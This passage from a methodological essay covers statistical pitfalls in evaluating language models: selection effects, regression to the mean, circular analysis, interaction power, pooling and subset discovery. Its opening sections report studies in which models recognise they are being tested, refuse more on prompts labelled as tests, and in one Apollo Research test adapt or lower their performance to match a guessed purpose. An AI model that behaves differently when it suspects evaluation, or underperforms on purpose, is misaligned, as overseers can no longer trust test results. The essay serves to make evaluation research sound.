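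*The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* compared existing prompts instead. Six models refused prompts labelled as tests 7.5 to 13.0 points more often than prompts labelled as ordinary use, and the label predicted refusals better than mentions of a test in the reasoning did. But the labels were not assigned at random. Test prompts may ask for more harmful things, in which case models would refuse them more often even without recognising a test.

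Souly and colleagues avoided this problem in part by holding the tasks constant. They took real coding sessions from their own institute, had a language model summarise each task, and ran the same tasks in a simulated environment. Most models did no better than chance at identifying which of two sessions came from a test, and the best was right 62% of the time. When the simulation instead contained opportunities to sabotage safety research, the models identified it as a test more often. The models therefore seem to have recognised the test more from the unusual tasks than from the simulated environment.

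This distinction affects whether the test result applies to real use. If a model becomes suspicious because the environment is unrealistic, it may behave differently with real users. If it becomes suspicious because of the task, the same task would probably make it suspicious in real use too. Souly and colleagues argue that a test with the same mix of tasks as real use could then still be representative, even though the model often suspects it is being tested.

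### Evaluation awareness in capability tests

Models also recognise capability tests. In the study with the specially trained model, the original Qwen3.5-27B noted that it was answering a test question in 34.5% of responses on MMLU, but in only 0.5% on the harmful requests in HarmBench. It commented on someone's intention to evaluate it in 0% of responses on MMLU and 14.0% on HarmBench. Models may have less reason to act on recognising a capability test, though, and may still simply answer a physics question that they identify as an exam question.

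Awareness could lower a capability score if the model deliberately underperforms (*sandbagging*). In one of Apollo Research's tests for this, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes tried to adapt its behaviour to its guess about what the test measured. According to Forkast, the guess was completely wrong in roughly 70% of those cases, and the model chose strategies that didn't work for the test. The effect on a score may therefore depend on what result the model treats as good. If it aims too low in some runs and tries harder in others, the average score could stay almost the same.

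The existing experiments on refusal and covert actions don't show how large such effects are on ordinary capability benchmarks. An evaluator could measure this by collecting partial solutions to the same items, keeping those that don't mention a test, and randomly choosing whether to insert a statement about being tested or a neutral statement of the same length. The evaluator would then compare the pass probabilities. Different statements would need separate estimates, for example a statement that a high score will lead to wider use and a statement that it will lead to new restrictions.

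## Can the split itself create an effect?

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 1,000 items, and an evaluator tries every item ten times. By luck, about 55 items (5.5%) get eight or more successes, and these average 82%. When the evaluator tries them again under a new prompt that makes no difference, they average 50%, an apparent fall of 32 points. Another 55 or so items get two successes or fewer the first time, and these appear to rise by 32 points. The aggregate score stays at 50%, so the prompt appears to have two large effects that cancel out.

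This is *regression to the mean*. An extreme score is usually extreme partly through luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to a new set of trials. Roughly,

expected retest score = mean + r × (first score − mean)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores across items, or their reliability. In the example r is zero, because the items differ only by chance. Items on real benchmarks differ in difficulty, which makes r larger and the regression smaller. If half the items have a pass probability of 50% and half 90%, those with eight or more successes average 91% at first and 88% on the retest.

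A correlation between baseline and change has the same problem. The change is the later score minus the baseline, so a lucky baseline makes the change look worse. If the true scores haven't changed, the expected correlation is −√((1 − r)/2), where r is the reliability. It is −0.71 for the 1,000 identical items and still −0.22 at a reliability of 0.9. This is one reason weak items tended to improve and strong ones to decline in Cacioli's comparison of model versions. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example from neuroscience in which a manipulation has no overall effect on how often a group of neurons fire, but the researchers notice that some neurons speed up and others slow down. They divide the neurons by their baseline activity and get a significant interaction.

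*Fisher-Rao Distance Detects Shifts in Kinematic Profiles under Cognitive Load* (2026), a study of how mental load affects people's movements, uses two checks that would also work for benchmark items. The first pools each participant's measurements from both conditions, randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the correlation between baseline and change. Repeating this many times shows how strong a correlation noise alone produces. The second check correlates the change with the average of the two scores instead of the baseline. The covariance is then half the difference between the two conditions' variances, so it is negative only if scores in the second condition are less spread out. This check requires the same number of trials per item in both conditions, because using fewer trials also spreads the scores out.

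### Selecting people who seem unaware

Many experiments on unconscious perception and learning select people or trials by a noisy score. The researchers measure whether people are aware of something, keep those who seem unaware, and test whether it influenced them anyway. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, argued that this method can produce apparently unconscious effects even if there are none.

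He reanalysed an experiment in which 40 people searched for a letter T among Ls. Some displays appeared repeatedly, and people found the T in these about 81 milliseconds faster than in new ones. Afterwards they saw the repeated displays without the T and guessed which quarter of the screen it had been in. In the first half of this awareness test, 14 people scored at or below the chance level of 25%. Many of them had evidently been unlucky rather than unaware, because in the second half they scored 8 points higher on average, with nine improving and two getting worse. The correlation between the two halves was only 0.37. Taken alone, the first half would have suggested that these 14 had learned the displays without being aware of it, since they had been 116 milliseconds faster on repeated ones.

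Shanks also simulated 200 people whose awareness and performance scores each reflected a single quantity, their knowledge, plus separate random error. In this simulation, nobody could truly perform above chance without awareness. Yet the people with awareness scores of zero or less had an average performance score of 64, compared with 101 for the whole group.

Selecting single trials causes the same problem. Suppose a brief image speeds up a response by 100 milliseconds when the person sees it and not at all otherwise. If people see half the images but misreport 31% of both the seen and the unseen trials, then 31% of the trials reported as "unseen" were actually seen, and those reported as "unseen" show an average effect of 31 milliseconds. An evaluator who selects runs that don't mention a test faces this problem too. If the model noticed the test in some of those runs without mentioning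 it, a hint that it is being tested can appear to affect the model even when it hasn't noticed the test.

The length of the test matters more than the choice of cutoff. Yaron (2023) describes a typical rule that excludes everyone who scores above 65% on a test where guessing would score 50% on average. With 20 trials, a person whose true accuracy is 70% has a 39% chance of scoring 65% or less and being counted as unaware. With 100 trials, the chance is about 16%.

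Regression doesn't prove that an effect without awareness is false. Shanks discusses an experiment by Clark and Squire in which people learned to blink at a sound that signaled a puff of air. People who seemed unaware of the connection still learned to blink when the sound and puff overlapped, but not when there was a gap between them. The correlation between awareness and learning was near zero with the overlap and about 0.7 with the gap, so regression predicts the same pattern. But the correlation would also be near zero if learning really didn't require awareness. Shanks concedes that his account doesn't explain why the correlations differ.

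Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin disputed his conclusions in 2021, and *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* is a reply to them. Other researchers have tried to repair the method. Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding pitfalls*, propose a Bayes factor, which compares how probable a person's score would be if they had no knowledge and if they had some. People then count as unaware only if their scores support "no knowledge". A non-significant score isn't enough, because it may just come from a short test. Dienes, in *When does selecting out conscious trials create regression to the mean?*, applies a similar idea to single trials and tests whether awareness lies within a small interval around zero. Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer are more pessimistic. They argue from signal detection theory that sensitivity to the stimulus can be uncomfortably high even when researchers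 select trials after the fact.

Shanks recommends measuring awareness twice, independently, once to select people and once to estimate how aware the selected people are. An evaluator can easily do this by running more trials. Sometimes selection is unnecessary. In an early experiment by Sidis, people sat so far from a card that they saw only a blurred dot, yet they guessed the character on it much better than chance. They sat at that distance on every trial, so Sidis did not need to select the trials on which people reported seeing nothing.

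### Choosing and measuring with the same data

In brain imaging, researchers often choose which data to analyse based on the same effect they want to measure. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this *double dipping*. They demonstrated it on brain scans of people who viewed pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They first used all the data to pick the voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) whose activity differed between any two conditions, and only then divided the data into a training half and a test half.

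A simple classifier used brain data to identify both the kind of object and the person's task with more than 90% accuracy, where chance was 50%. When the researchers replaced the brain data with random numbers, they got equivalent results, because they had used the test half of the data to help choose the voxels. Once they chose voxels from separate data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so that finding was an artifact of how the voxels had been chosen. Accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% but stayed significant, so that effect was real but had been exaggerated.

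Linear probes on language models carry the same risk. A probe that reads 100 activations can almost always separate 100 items perfectly, even if the labels are random, so evaluators test probes on held-out items. This test fails if they choose the layer or the activations by looking at all the items, including the held-out ones.

The distortion can be subtler when the selected data contain a real effect. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They selected the voxels that responded more to A than to D, then compared A with B in the same data. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, because the selection favoured voxels whose measured response to A was high by chance. In the same way, an evaluator gives prompt A an unfair advantage over prompt B by picking the items on which A beat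 an old prompt and then reusing A's trials to compare it with B.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked 134 brain-imaging papers from 2008 in five leading journals and found that 42% contained at least one such analysis. They did not conclude that all of the 42% were wrong, since the distortion may be small or the main claim may not depend on it.

### Harmless selections

A selection is harmless if noise in the measured effect does not influence it. An evaluator can safely sort items by subject, by difficulty ratings people gave beforehand, by another model's results, or by separate trials of the same model. The selected items may still differ from the rest in other ways, but noise in the measured trials no longer biases the comparison towards one condition.

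Sometimes the same trials can be used both to select items and to compare prompts. If both prompts have equally many trials per item, the evaluator can select items by their average score across the two prompts and then compare the prompts on those items. When the prompts don't differ, luck under one prompt helps an item get selected as much as luck under the other. This doesn't work with unequal numbers of trials. Suppose every item has a 50% pass probability, and the evaluator runs 40 trials per item with prompt A and 10 with prompt B. Items whose two scores average about 60% will typically have about 54% under A and 66% under B, because B's scores vary more by chance.

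Counting successes over all 50 trials together avoids this bias. In *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020) study a similar remedy for recordings of electrical brain activity, where the researcher pools trials from all conditions before choosing the time window to analyse.

*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* disputes the claim that using data twice always invalidates statistical inference. The definition by Kriegeskorte and colleagues already allows for this objection, since it counts reuse as an error only when the selection and the test would be dependent even if there were no effect.

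Researchers disagree more about what to publish. *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues) collects five researchers' separate answers to the same questions. They agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size. Kriegeskorte and Vul would leave them out of papers, whereas Nichols would allow them if the paper clearly labels them and uses a valid method to detect the effect. Nichols also thought that circularity causes few false discoveries but many exaggerated effect sizes, and that the exaggeration shrinks as the true effect grows relative to the noise.

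The five also distinguished between measuring the same people again and measuring new people. This parallels the difference between a benchmark's fixed items and the wider population of similar items.

### The irrelevant-context study with separate trials

Zhang and colleagues' study of meaningless text shows how much selection can inflate a result. The table gives the fall for the worst-affected tenth of items, first when the same trials are used both to select that tenth and to measure its fall, and then with the split-sample analysis.

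| Model | Benchmark | Fall, same trials (points) | Fall, separate trials (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 16.9 | 5.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPQA Diamond | 26.6 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPQA Diamond | 28.9 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | MMLU-Pro | 36.8 | 29.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | GPQA Diamond | 65.3 | 61.7 |

More than two thirds of the first fall disappears, but hardly any of the last does. Mistral's worst items changed so much that chance had little effect on which items were selected as the worst. The figures in the last column probably understate the fall in the truly worst tenth, because half the trials are not enough to identify those items exactly.

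The second comparison concerns whether a model changes its answers more on questions it was already uncertain about. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty as s(1 − s), where s is the success rate on a question without the text. This measure is highest when s is 50% and zero when s is 0% or 100%. Across 1,690 questions, uncertainty correlated with the squared change in GPT-5.4's results at 0.66 when both measures used all the trials, but at only 0.21 when they used separate trials. The lower correlation was the same whether changes were measured in percentage points or in log-odds, so a difference of scale doesn't explain the drop.

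Part of the higher figure is noise. As in Temkit's data on earlier verdicts, uncertain items have noisier scores, so they appear to change more even if the context has no effect.

The shared trials add to this. Suppose an item with a pass probability of 90% happens to pass only 14 of the 20 trials without the text. It will look uncertain, and it will appear to change by 20 points if it passes 90% of the trials with the text.

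To remove both problems, Zhang and colleagues divided each item's trials without the text into three parts and those with it into two. They used one part to measure uncertainty and the other four to estimate the change twice. They then multiplied the two estimates instead of squaring one. Because the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the product averages to the true squared change.

The drop from 0.66 to 0.21 exaggerates how much of the relationship was spurious. Splitting the trials also makes each measure noisier, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that even a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of only about 0.43. Dividing 0.21 by 0.43 suggests an underlying correlation of roughly 0.5, though this correction is approximate because it assumes a different correlation coefficient. Uncertainty probably helps predict which items will change, but the original 0.66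 was not good evidence of it.

### Twenty splits and one discovery

Testing many splits also increases the chance of a false discovery. If an evaluator tests 20 independent splits at the 5% level and none has a true effect, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. With five splits, it is 23%. An evaluator can easily reach 20 splits, because trial records might include the subject, question length, reasoning length, several measures of confidence, and position in the conversation. Standard corrections keep the overall chance of a false discovery low by making each test stricter, but they work only if the evaluator counts every test they ran.

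Choosing the cutoff for a single split also gives the evaluator several chances to find an effect. "Long reasoning" might mean the longest quarter, half or three quarters of trials. If reasoning length is irrelevant and the evaluator reports whichever of these three splits gives the strongest interaction, the chance of a significant result is about 12%. This is lower than the 14% for three independent tests because the splits overlap, which makes their results correlated.

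The count can be too low even when the evaluator runs only one test. Suppose she compares two prompts, sees a larger difference among the short-reasoning trials than among the long ones, and tests only the short ones at the 5% level. If the long ones had shown the larger difference, she would have tested those instead. Her chance of a false alarm is therefore 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the *garden of forking paths*, because it comes from the analyses a researcher would have chosen if the data had come out differently.

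This can happen without anyone intending it. *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, which is about brain imaging, notes that researchers may keep adjusting an analysis until its results agree with earlier studies. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* praises one paper for saying openly that its authors chose the time windows after looking at the data. More often, researchers alternate between plotting and testing for months and lose track of which came first.

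Medicine has a famous example in ISIS-2, a trial published in 1988 in which about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks received aspirin or a placebo. Aspirin clearly reduced deaths. To show how misleading subgroups can be, the investigators also divided the patients by star sign:

| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 (11.1%) | 147 (10.2%) |
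| All others | 654 (9.0%) | 869 (12.1%) |
| Everyone | 804 (9.4%) | 1,016 (11.8%) |

Aspirin appears slightly harmful for Geminis and Libras and very beneficial for everyone else. You can't detect the mistake by testing the interaction directly. The two effects differ by about 4 points, with a standard error of 1.3. That is 3.1 standard errors from zero, which would be convincing if the two signs had been chosen in advance. But there are 66 ways to choose two signs out of twelve. If aspirin worked equally well for all of them, the least favourable pair would still differ from the rest by about 2.1 standard errors on average.

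A more common mistake is to skip the interaction test. Suppose a new prompt raises accuracy by 10 points when the model is confident and by 6 points when it is unsure, each with a standard error of 4. The first gain is significant and the second is not, so someone might conclude that the prompt works only when the model is confident. But the gains differ by only 4 points, with a standard error of √(4² + 4²) = 5.7, so there is no good evidence that the true gains differ. If the true gains are equal and each test has a 50% chance of detecting its gain, half of such studies will have one significant result and one nonsignificant result.

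### Percentage points and log-odds

Some interactions exist on one scale and vanish on another, even with unlimited data. Suppose a prompt raises the success rate on hard items from 50% to 73% and on easy ones from 90% to 96%. In percentage points, the gain is 23 for the hard items and 6 for the easy ones. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), rise by about 1 for both, so there is no interaction on that scale. Conversely, gains from 50% to 55% and from 90% to 95% are equal in points, but in log-odds the second is almost four times the first.

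The right scale depends on the claim. Percentage points measure how many more answers will be correct, and only they add up to the change in the aggregate score. Log-odds are more useful for testing whether hard items gained more than they would from a general improvement, because in the simplest item response theory model, a rise in ability adds the same amount to every item's log-odds.

Zhang and colleagues needed the second comparison because uncertain items can change more in either direction. They estimated that the meaningless text shifted items by an average of −0.19 in log-odds, which lowers a 50% item by about 5 points and a 95% item by only 1. They simulated data in which every item shifted by this amount and analysed them with the same separate-trials method. The correlation between uncertainty and squared change stayed between −0.02 and 0.04, so a uniform shift could not have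 produced the observed 0.21.

A floor or ceiling can also make a model look robust. GPT-4.1's Instability on Humanity's Last Exam was only 1.0 points, but the model solved 3.8% of the questions without the text, so it had few correct answers to lose. GPT-5.5's Instability of 2.4 points on SimpleQA is better evidence of robustness because that model started at 50%.

Converting to log-odds doesn't recover differences hidden by a floor or ceiling. If a model solves an item in 20 out of 20 trials, the log-odds are infinite, so Zhang and colleagues added half a success and half a failure to each count. Then a drop from 20 to 19 successes lowers the log-odds by 1.15, while a drop from 10 to 9 lowers them by 0.19. One unlucky answer at the ceiling therefore shifts the log-odds six times as much as one in the middle, and a few such answers can create an interaction in log-odds.

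If a prompt raises the success rate in one subset and lowers it in another, the effects have opposite signs on both scales, so a claim that they cancel out doesn't depend on the choice of scale. A claim that an effect is merely larger in one subset depends on the scale unless it holds on both.

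## How can a real conditional effect be detected, and with how many trials?

An interaction is the difference between two conditional effects, each of which is a difference between two averages. Its estimate therefore combines the errors of four averages, so an evaluation large enough to measure the overall effect can be far too small to measure the interaction.

### Why interactions need larger samples

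Andrew Gelman works out the difference in his weblog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose an experiment has N trials, half under each prompt, and half of each prompt's trials fall in each of two states. If σ is the standard deviation of a single result, the standard errors are

overall effect: √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

interaction: √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

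Gelman then assumes that the interaction is half the size of the overall effect, as when a prompt raises the score by 25 points in one state and 15 in the other. Because the interaction also has twice the standard error, its ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the interaction needs 4² = 16 times as many trials to reach the same ratio as the overall effect.

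*Power* is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size. At the 5% significance level, 80% power requires a true effect of 2.8 standard errors. If a study just reaches 80% power for the overall effect, the interaction is 0.7 standard errors from zero, and the study has only 10% power to detect it. Estimates of the interaction that do reach significance overstate its size more than threefold on average.

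The factor of 16 depends on the assumed effect sizes. With gains of 30 and 10 points it falls to 4, and with gains of 40 and 0 points the two tests need the same number of trials. If the effects are +10 and −10 points, the overall effect is zero, so no sample size can reveal one, but the interaction is 20 points.

Evaluators may also find an effect first and then test whether it weakens in a new setting. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calculates that if the effect drops by 70%, the follow-up needs four times as many participants per group as the first study. The follow-up also has four groups instead of two, so an evaluator who needed 1,000 trials to find an effect in fresh contexts would need about 8,000 to show that it is 70% weaker in long ones.

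All such calculations require a guess at the effect size, and small pilot studies are a poor source for it. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (Gelman, Krefman and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which 94 of 100 treated patients and 90 of 100 untreated patients survive, giving an estimated effect of 4 percentage points with a standard error of 4. If the true effect is 1 point, a sample size based on the pilot is 16 times too small to detect it, and about 250 times too small to detect an interaction half as large.

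They suggest starting from the effect X that the treatment has when it works as intended. If effects range from zero to X and half the people don't respond at all, the average is about X/4. On a benchmark, items that the model always or never solves often correspond to the people who don't respond. A prompt that might add 12 points where it works would have an assumed average effect of 3 points.

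### A 10-point effect in a tenth of the trials

Suppose accuracy is about 50%, and a prompt adds 10 points in a state that occurs in 10% of trials and nothing elsewhere. For 80% power at the 5% level, detecting a difference δ between two prompts takes

n = 7.85 × 2 × 0.25/δ²

independent trials per prompt. Here 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)², and 0.25 is the variance of one right-or-wrong result at 50% accuracy.

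| Test | Difference to detect | Trials per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 1 point | 39,000 |
| Effect within the state, named in advance | 10 points | 3,900 |
| Effect in the state minus effect elsewhere | 10 points | 4,400 |

The second test needs only 390 trials in the state, but the evaluator must run 3,900 in total to get that many. For the third test, 2 × 0.25 in the formula becomes 0.5/0.1 + 0.5/0.9 = 5.56. The third test needs only slightly more trials than the second because trials outside the state are plentiful. It also distinguishes a conditional effect from a 10-point gain everywhere, which would pass the second test.

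These counts are for an evaluator who recognises the state without error. With the classifier from the earlier example, which correctly flags 80% of trials in the state and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the measured difference shrinks from 10 points to 4.5. The third test then needs about 14,000 trials per prompt.

If the state can be measured before the condition, for instance halfway through the model's reasoning, the evaluator can stop most of the trials outside the state at that point instead of completing them. With equal numbers in and out of the state, the third test needs about 1,570 completed trials per prompt, but the evaluator still has to start about 7,850 to find enough in the state.

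Adding trials until the result becomes significant is not a legitimate way to use fewer trials. Hermann, Hu and Mozer, in *Experimental Design and Analysis for AI Researchers*, list it as a way to manufacture a finding and recommend fixing the sample size in advance. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a Bayesian alternative, in which a formal rule determines when an item, or a whole group of items, has had enough trials. This rule should also be written into the plan before data collection begins.

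### Repeated trials on the same items

Few benchmarks have 39,000 items, so most of these trials would be repeats, which are not independent. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed about 80% of the problems either in all five runs or in none. The *intraclass correlation* ρ, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between items, had a median of 0.74. With R runs per item, treating all runs as independent understates the variance of the score by the *design effect*,

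1 + (R − 1)ρ

which is about 4 for five runs. For estimating accuracy on new items of the same kind, 39,000 trials made up of 7,800 items with five runs each are worth only about 9,800 trials on separate items. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%.

Repetition helps much more when the evaluator compares two prompts on the same items, because each item's difficulty affects both prompts and cancels out. Miller gives a formula for the number of items n in such a comparison:

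n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

K is the number of trials per item under each prompt, σ² is the average variance of a single trial of an item, and ω² is the variance of the prompt's true effect across items. At 50% accuracy and an intraclass correlation of 0.74, σ² is about 0.064. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, ω² is 0.01. Raising K from 1 to infinity then reduces the term in brackets from 0.138 to 0.010, a factor of 14. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, the corresponding factor for a single prompt's score had a median of 1.34.

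The best way to spend a budget also depends on whether the goal is to measure one score or a difference between prompts. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs per item from the cost of a new item and the cost of a run. If an item costs as much as four runs, their formula gives a single run per item for measuring one score. Adapting the formula to a difference between prompts means replacing the variance between items with ω². With the values above, the adapted formula gives about five runs per prompt.

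Repeating trials on the same items does not reduce ω², however. A subset with 10% of GPQA Diamond has about 20 items. If the prompt's true effect varies between them with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error for new items of that kind cannot fall below 15/√20 = 3.4 points. Even with unlimited trials, the evaluator has 80% power only for effects above 9.4 points. For a claim about those 20 items alone, the standard error does not include ω².

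### Pairs and clusters

Pairing scores can make a difference easier to detect. In a small example from Hermann and colleagues, one model's five scores average 51 and another's average 41, with a wide spread in both. An unpaired test gives a p-value of 0.53. But if each pair of scores comes from the same portion of the data, and the first model scores 5 to 15 points higher in every pair, a paired test gives a p-value of 0.003. To test an interaction in the same way when the state varies within items, the evaluator subtracts the prompt's effect outside the state from its effect inside the state for each item, then averages these differences.

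Pairing doesn't deal with items that resemble each other. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may miss several questions at once. *Clustered* standard errors allow for this by adding up the deviations within each passage before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) × √(Σ over clusters of (Σ within the cluster of (dᵢ − d̄))²)

Here dᵢ is the difference between prompts on item i and d̄ is the average difference. Errors with the same sign within a cluster add up, so they increase the total. For a single model's score on DROP, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one. The method assumes many independent clusters, and a subset with 60 questions from six passages has too few.

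### Hierarchical models and partial pooling

When an evaluator compares many small subsets, the most extreme estimates are usually among the noisiest. *Partial pooling* pulls each estimate towards the overall mean, and pulls noisy ones furthest. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) derives the standard formula:

pooled estimate = μ + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (observed − μ)

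μ is the mean effect over all subsets, τ is the standard deviation of the true effects around it, and s is the standard error in this subset. Suppose μ is 0 and τ is 3 points. An observed effect of 12 points shrinks to 2.4 if its standard error is 6, and to 9.6 if its standard error is 1.5. This is the formula for regression to the mean from the previous section, with the fraction as the reliability.

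The formula assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve. If one rare state has an effect of 12 points and 30 other subsets have none, the model estimates a small τ and shrinks the one real effect along with the noise. An evaluator with a specific reason to expect an effect in one state should therefore test that state separately.

A *mixed-effects* model combines pooling with the interaction test. For trials of the same items in two states, it might be

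log-odds of success = a + b·prompt + c·state + d·prompt·state + u + v·prompt

where prompt and state are each 0 or 1, and d is the interaction. Every item has its own u, which represents its easiness, and its own v, which represents how strongly it responds to the prompt. Both come from bell curves whose widths the model estimates. Leaving out v would treat repeated trials as independent evidence about the prompt. The model works in log-odds, so the evaluator has to convert its predictions to check the interaction in percentage points.

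*HiBayES*, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), fits such models with Bayesian methods. Luettgau and colleagues recommend these methods especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 results per group, where conventional error bars are unreliable. With so few results, the estimates depend heavily on the assumptions about τ, so the evaluator should try several.

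Luettgau and colleagues also argue that fitting all groups in one model makes corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary. Shrinkage curbs extreme estimates, but it cannot account for splits that the evaluator tried and left out of the model. They suggest testing for a difference by checking whether two 95% intervals overlap, which is stricter than a direct 5% test of the difference. If each effect has a standard error of 4 points, the two must differ by 15.7 points for the intervals not to overlap, but by only 11.1 points to pass the direct test.

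How much to pool is partly an empirical question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices who had a language model with novices who had only the internet, on five tasks. It fitted one statistical model with a separate effect for each task and another that pooled across tasks, then chose the pooled model because it predicted held-out results better. *DEPART* (2026) uses a hierarchical model to measure how much of the variation in scores across languages comes from the language itself and how much from its interactions with particular models and benchmarks.

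### Excess variation between runs

A binomial model assumes that an item's pass probability stays the same on every trial under a given prompt. A *beta-binomial* model lets the probability vary around its mean from one batch of trials to the next. The variance of the pass rate over K trials in a batch is

p(1 − p)/K × [1 + (K − 1)/(κ + 1)]

and a small κ means large variation. For 20 trials at p = 50%, the binomial standard error is 11 points. If κ is 9, the true one is 19.

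*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI tools can rediscover real software vulnerabilities, compared the two models on repeated attempts. The beta-binomial version of a one-parameter item response model predicted held-out results much better, by 155 units of log-probability (standard error 21). Buran and Čadek found a similar improvement on a mathematics contest and a benchmark for agents in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*. The ranking of the systems hardly changed, but standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty.

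The extra variation could come from instability or from a conditional effect, and a better fit doesn't show which. These models give each system a single ability, so if a system is unusually good at one item, its repeated attempts at that item will succeed together more often than its ability predicts, and κ will include this conditional effect in the excess variation. Running each item in several batches on different days would help to separate the two causes, because only instability changes the pass rate between batches.

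### Choosing what to shuffle

A permutation test requires no assumption about the shape of the noise, but what it tests depends on which labels the evaluator shuffles, as in the two studies of model updates. Shuffling the prompt labels removes every effect of the prompt, including one that is equal in both subsets, so a significant result doesn't establish an interaction. If the subsets contain different items, the evaluator can instead compute each item's difference between prompts and shuffle the *subset* labels across items. This preserves the overall effect and breaks only its link with the subset.

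This shuffle assumes that the differences are equally noisy in both subsets, which is often untrue when the subsets are unsure and confident items. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 32 points among 200 unsure items and 15 points among 800 confident ones. The true standard error of the interaction is then 2.3 points, but shuffling mixes the two groups and produces a spread of only 1.55 points. A test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate would have a rate of about 19%. Dividing the interaction by its standard error, recalculated after every shuffle, largely solves the problem.

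### Testing a list of named splits

An evaluator who tests several plausible splits can limit the share of reported findings that are false, which is less strict than trying to avoid any false finding. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all L tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is at most q × r/L, where q is the chosen limit, and reports the first r results. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and six values above 0.2. With q = 10%, the thresholds for the first four are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so the procedure reports the first three splits. If the p-values are valid and the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways, on average at most 10% of the reported findings are false.

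Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, compared Claude Haiku 4.5's error rates on questions with and without each of a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as being long. They used about half of the questions to select properties, trying both Benjamini–Hochberg and their own threshold based on randomly shuffled "decoy" properties. On the other half, a selected property had to show a difference of at least 10 points in the same direction.

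| Question set | Questions | Properties | False report, Benjamini–Hochberg | False report, decoys | Difference found 80% of the time, decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookups | 160 | 10 | 1.4% | 3.3% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 7 | 1.6% | 2.6% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 41 | 1.4% | 8.5% | 46–47 points |

The false-report columns give the chance of confirming at least one property when none is actually linked to errors. In the lookup task, which the researchers built, both methods confirmed the same six properties. The model failed 65% of the questions that required three lookups and 7.5% of those that required one. On the two public benchmarks, neither method confirmed any property.

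That absence is weak evidence, because in simulations with the same numbers of questions, the decoy method confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. A single planned test of a 10-point difference between two equal halves, with error rates of 40% and 50%, needs about 770 questions for 80% power. These are differences in error rate under one prompt. Detecting an interaction between property and prompt would usually require more data.

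Requiring a minimum effect keeps trivial differences out of the report, but it also limits power. If the minimum is 10 points and the true difference is also exactly 10, the measured difference will fall below the minimum about half the time, however many questions the evaluator adds. The minimum should therefore be well below the effect the evaluator most wants to find.

### Searching for unknown subsets

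A list of splits can include only those that someone thought of. In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described a system for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays whose overall score hid a serious weakness. It did much worse on patients without a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition, and these were the patients who still needed the diagnosis. The researchers called such failures *hidden stratification*.

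A *causal forest*, developed by Stefan Wager and Susan Athey, searches for subsets of items in which a treatment has different effects. It consists of many decision trees. Each tree divides a random sample of items by the characteristic, such as question length, that best separates large effects from small ones, then divides the resulting groups again. An *honest* tree splits its sample, using one half to choose the divisions and the other half to estimate the effect in each final group. Averaging over the trees gives a predicted effect for every combination of characteristics.

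The method assumes that prompts are randomly assigned and that the characteristics it uses couldn't have been changed by the prompt. Repeated trials of one item must stay in the same half, or the halves are no longer independent. The method also needs a lot of data. In a final group of 50 items, with one independent trial per item under each prompt, the estimated difference between two prompts has a standard error of 10 points at 50% accuracy. Averaging many trees only partly reduces this error.

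*Slice discovery* methods look for groups of items on which a model makes many errors. Some cluster the model's internal representations, and others combine descriptive attributes. Researchers test them on data with known problem groups. For example, a bird classifier trained on images that mostly show landbirds on land will often fail on landbirds in front of water. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on image classifiers. In the table, the first figure is the share of the ten most typical images in the best-matching group that belong to the known problem group. The second is the same share among all images in the best-matching group.

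| Method | Birds (Waterbirds) | Faces (CelebA) | Cats and dogs (MetaShift) |
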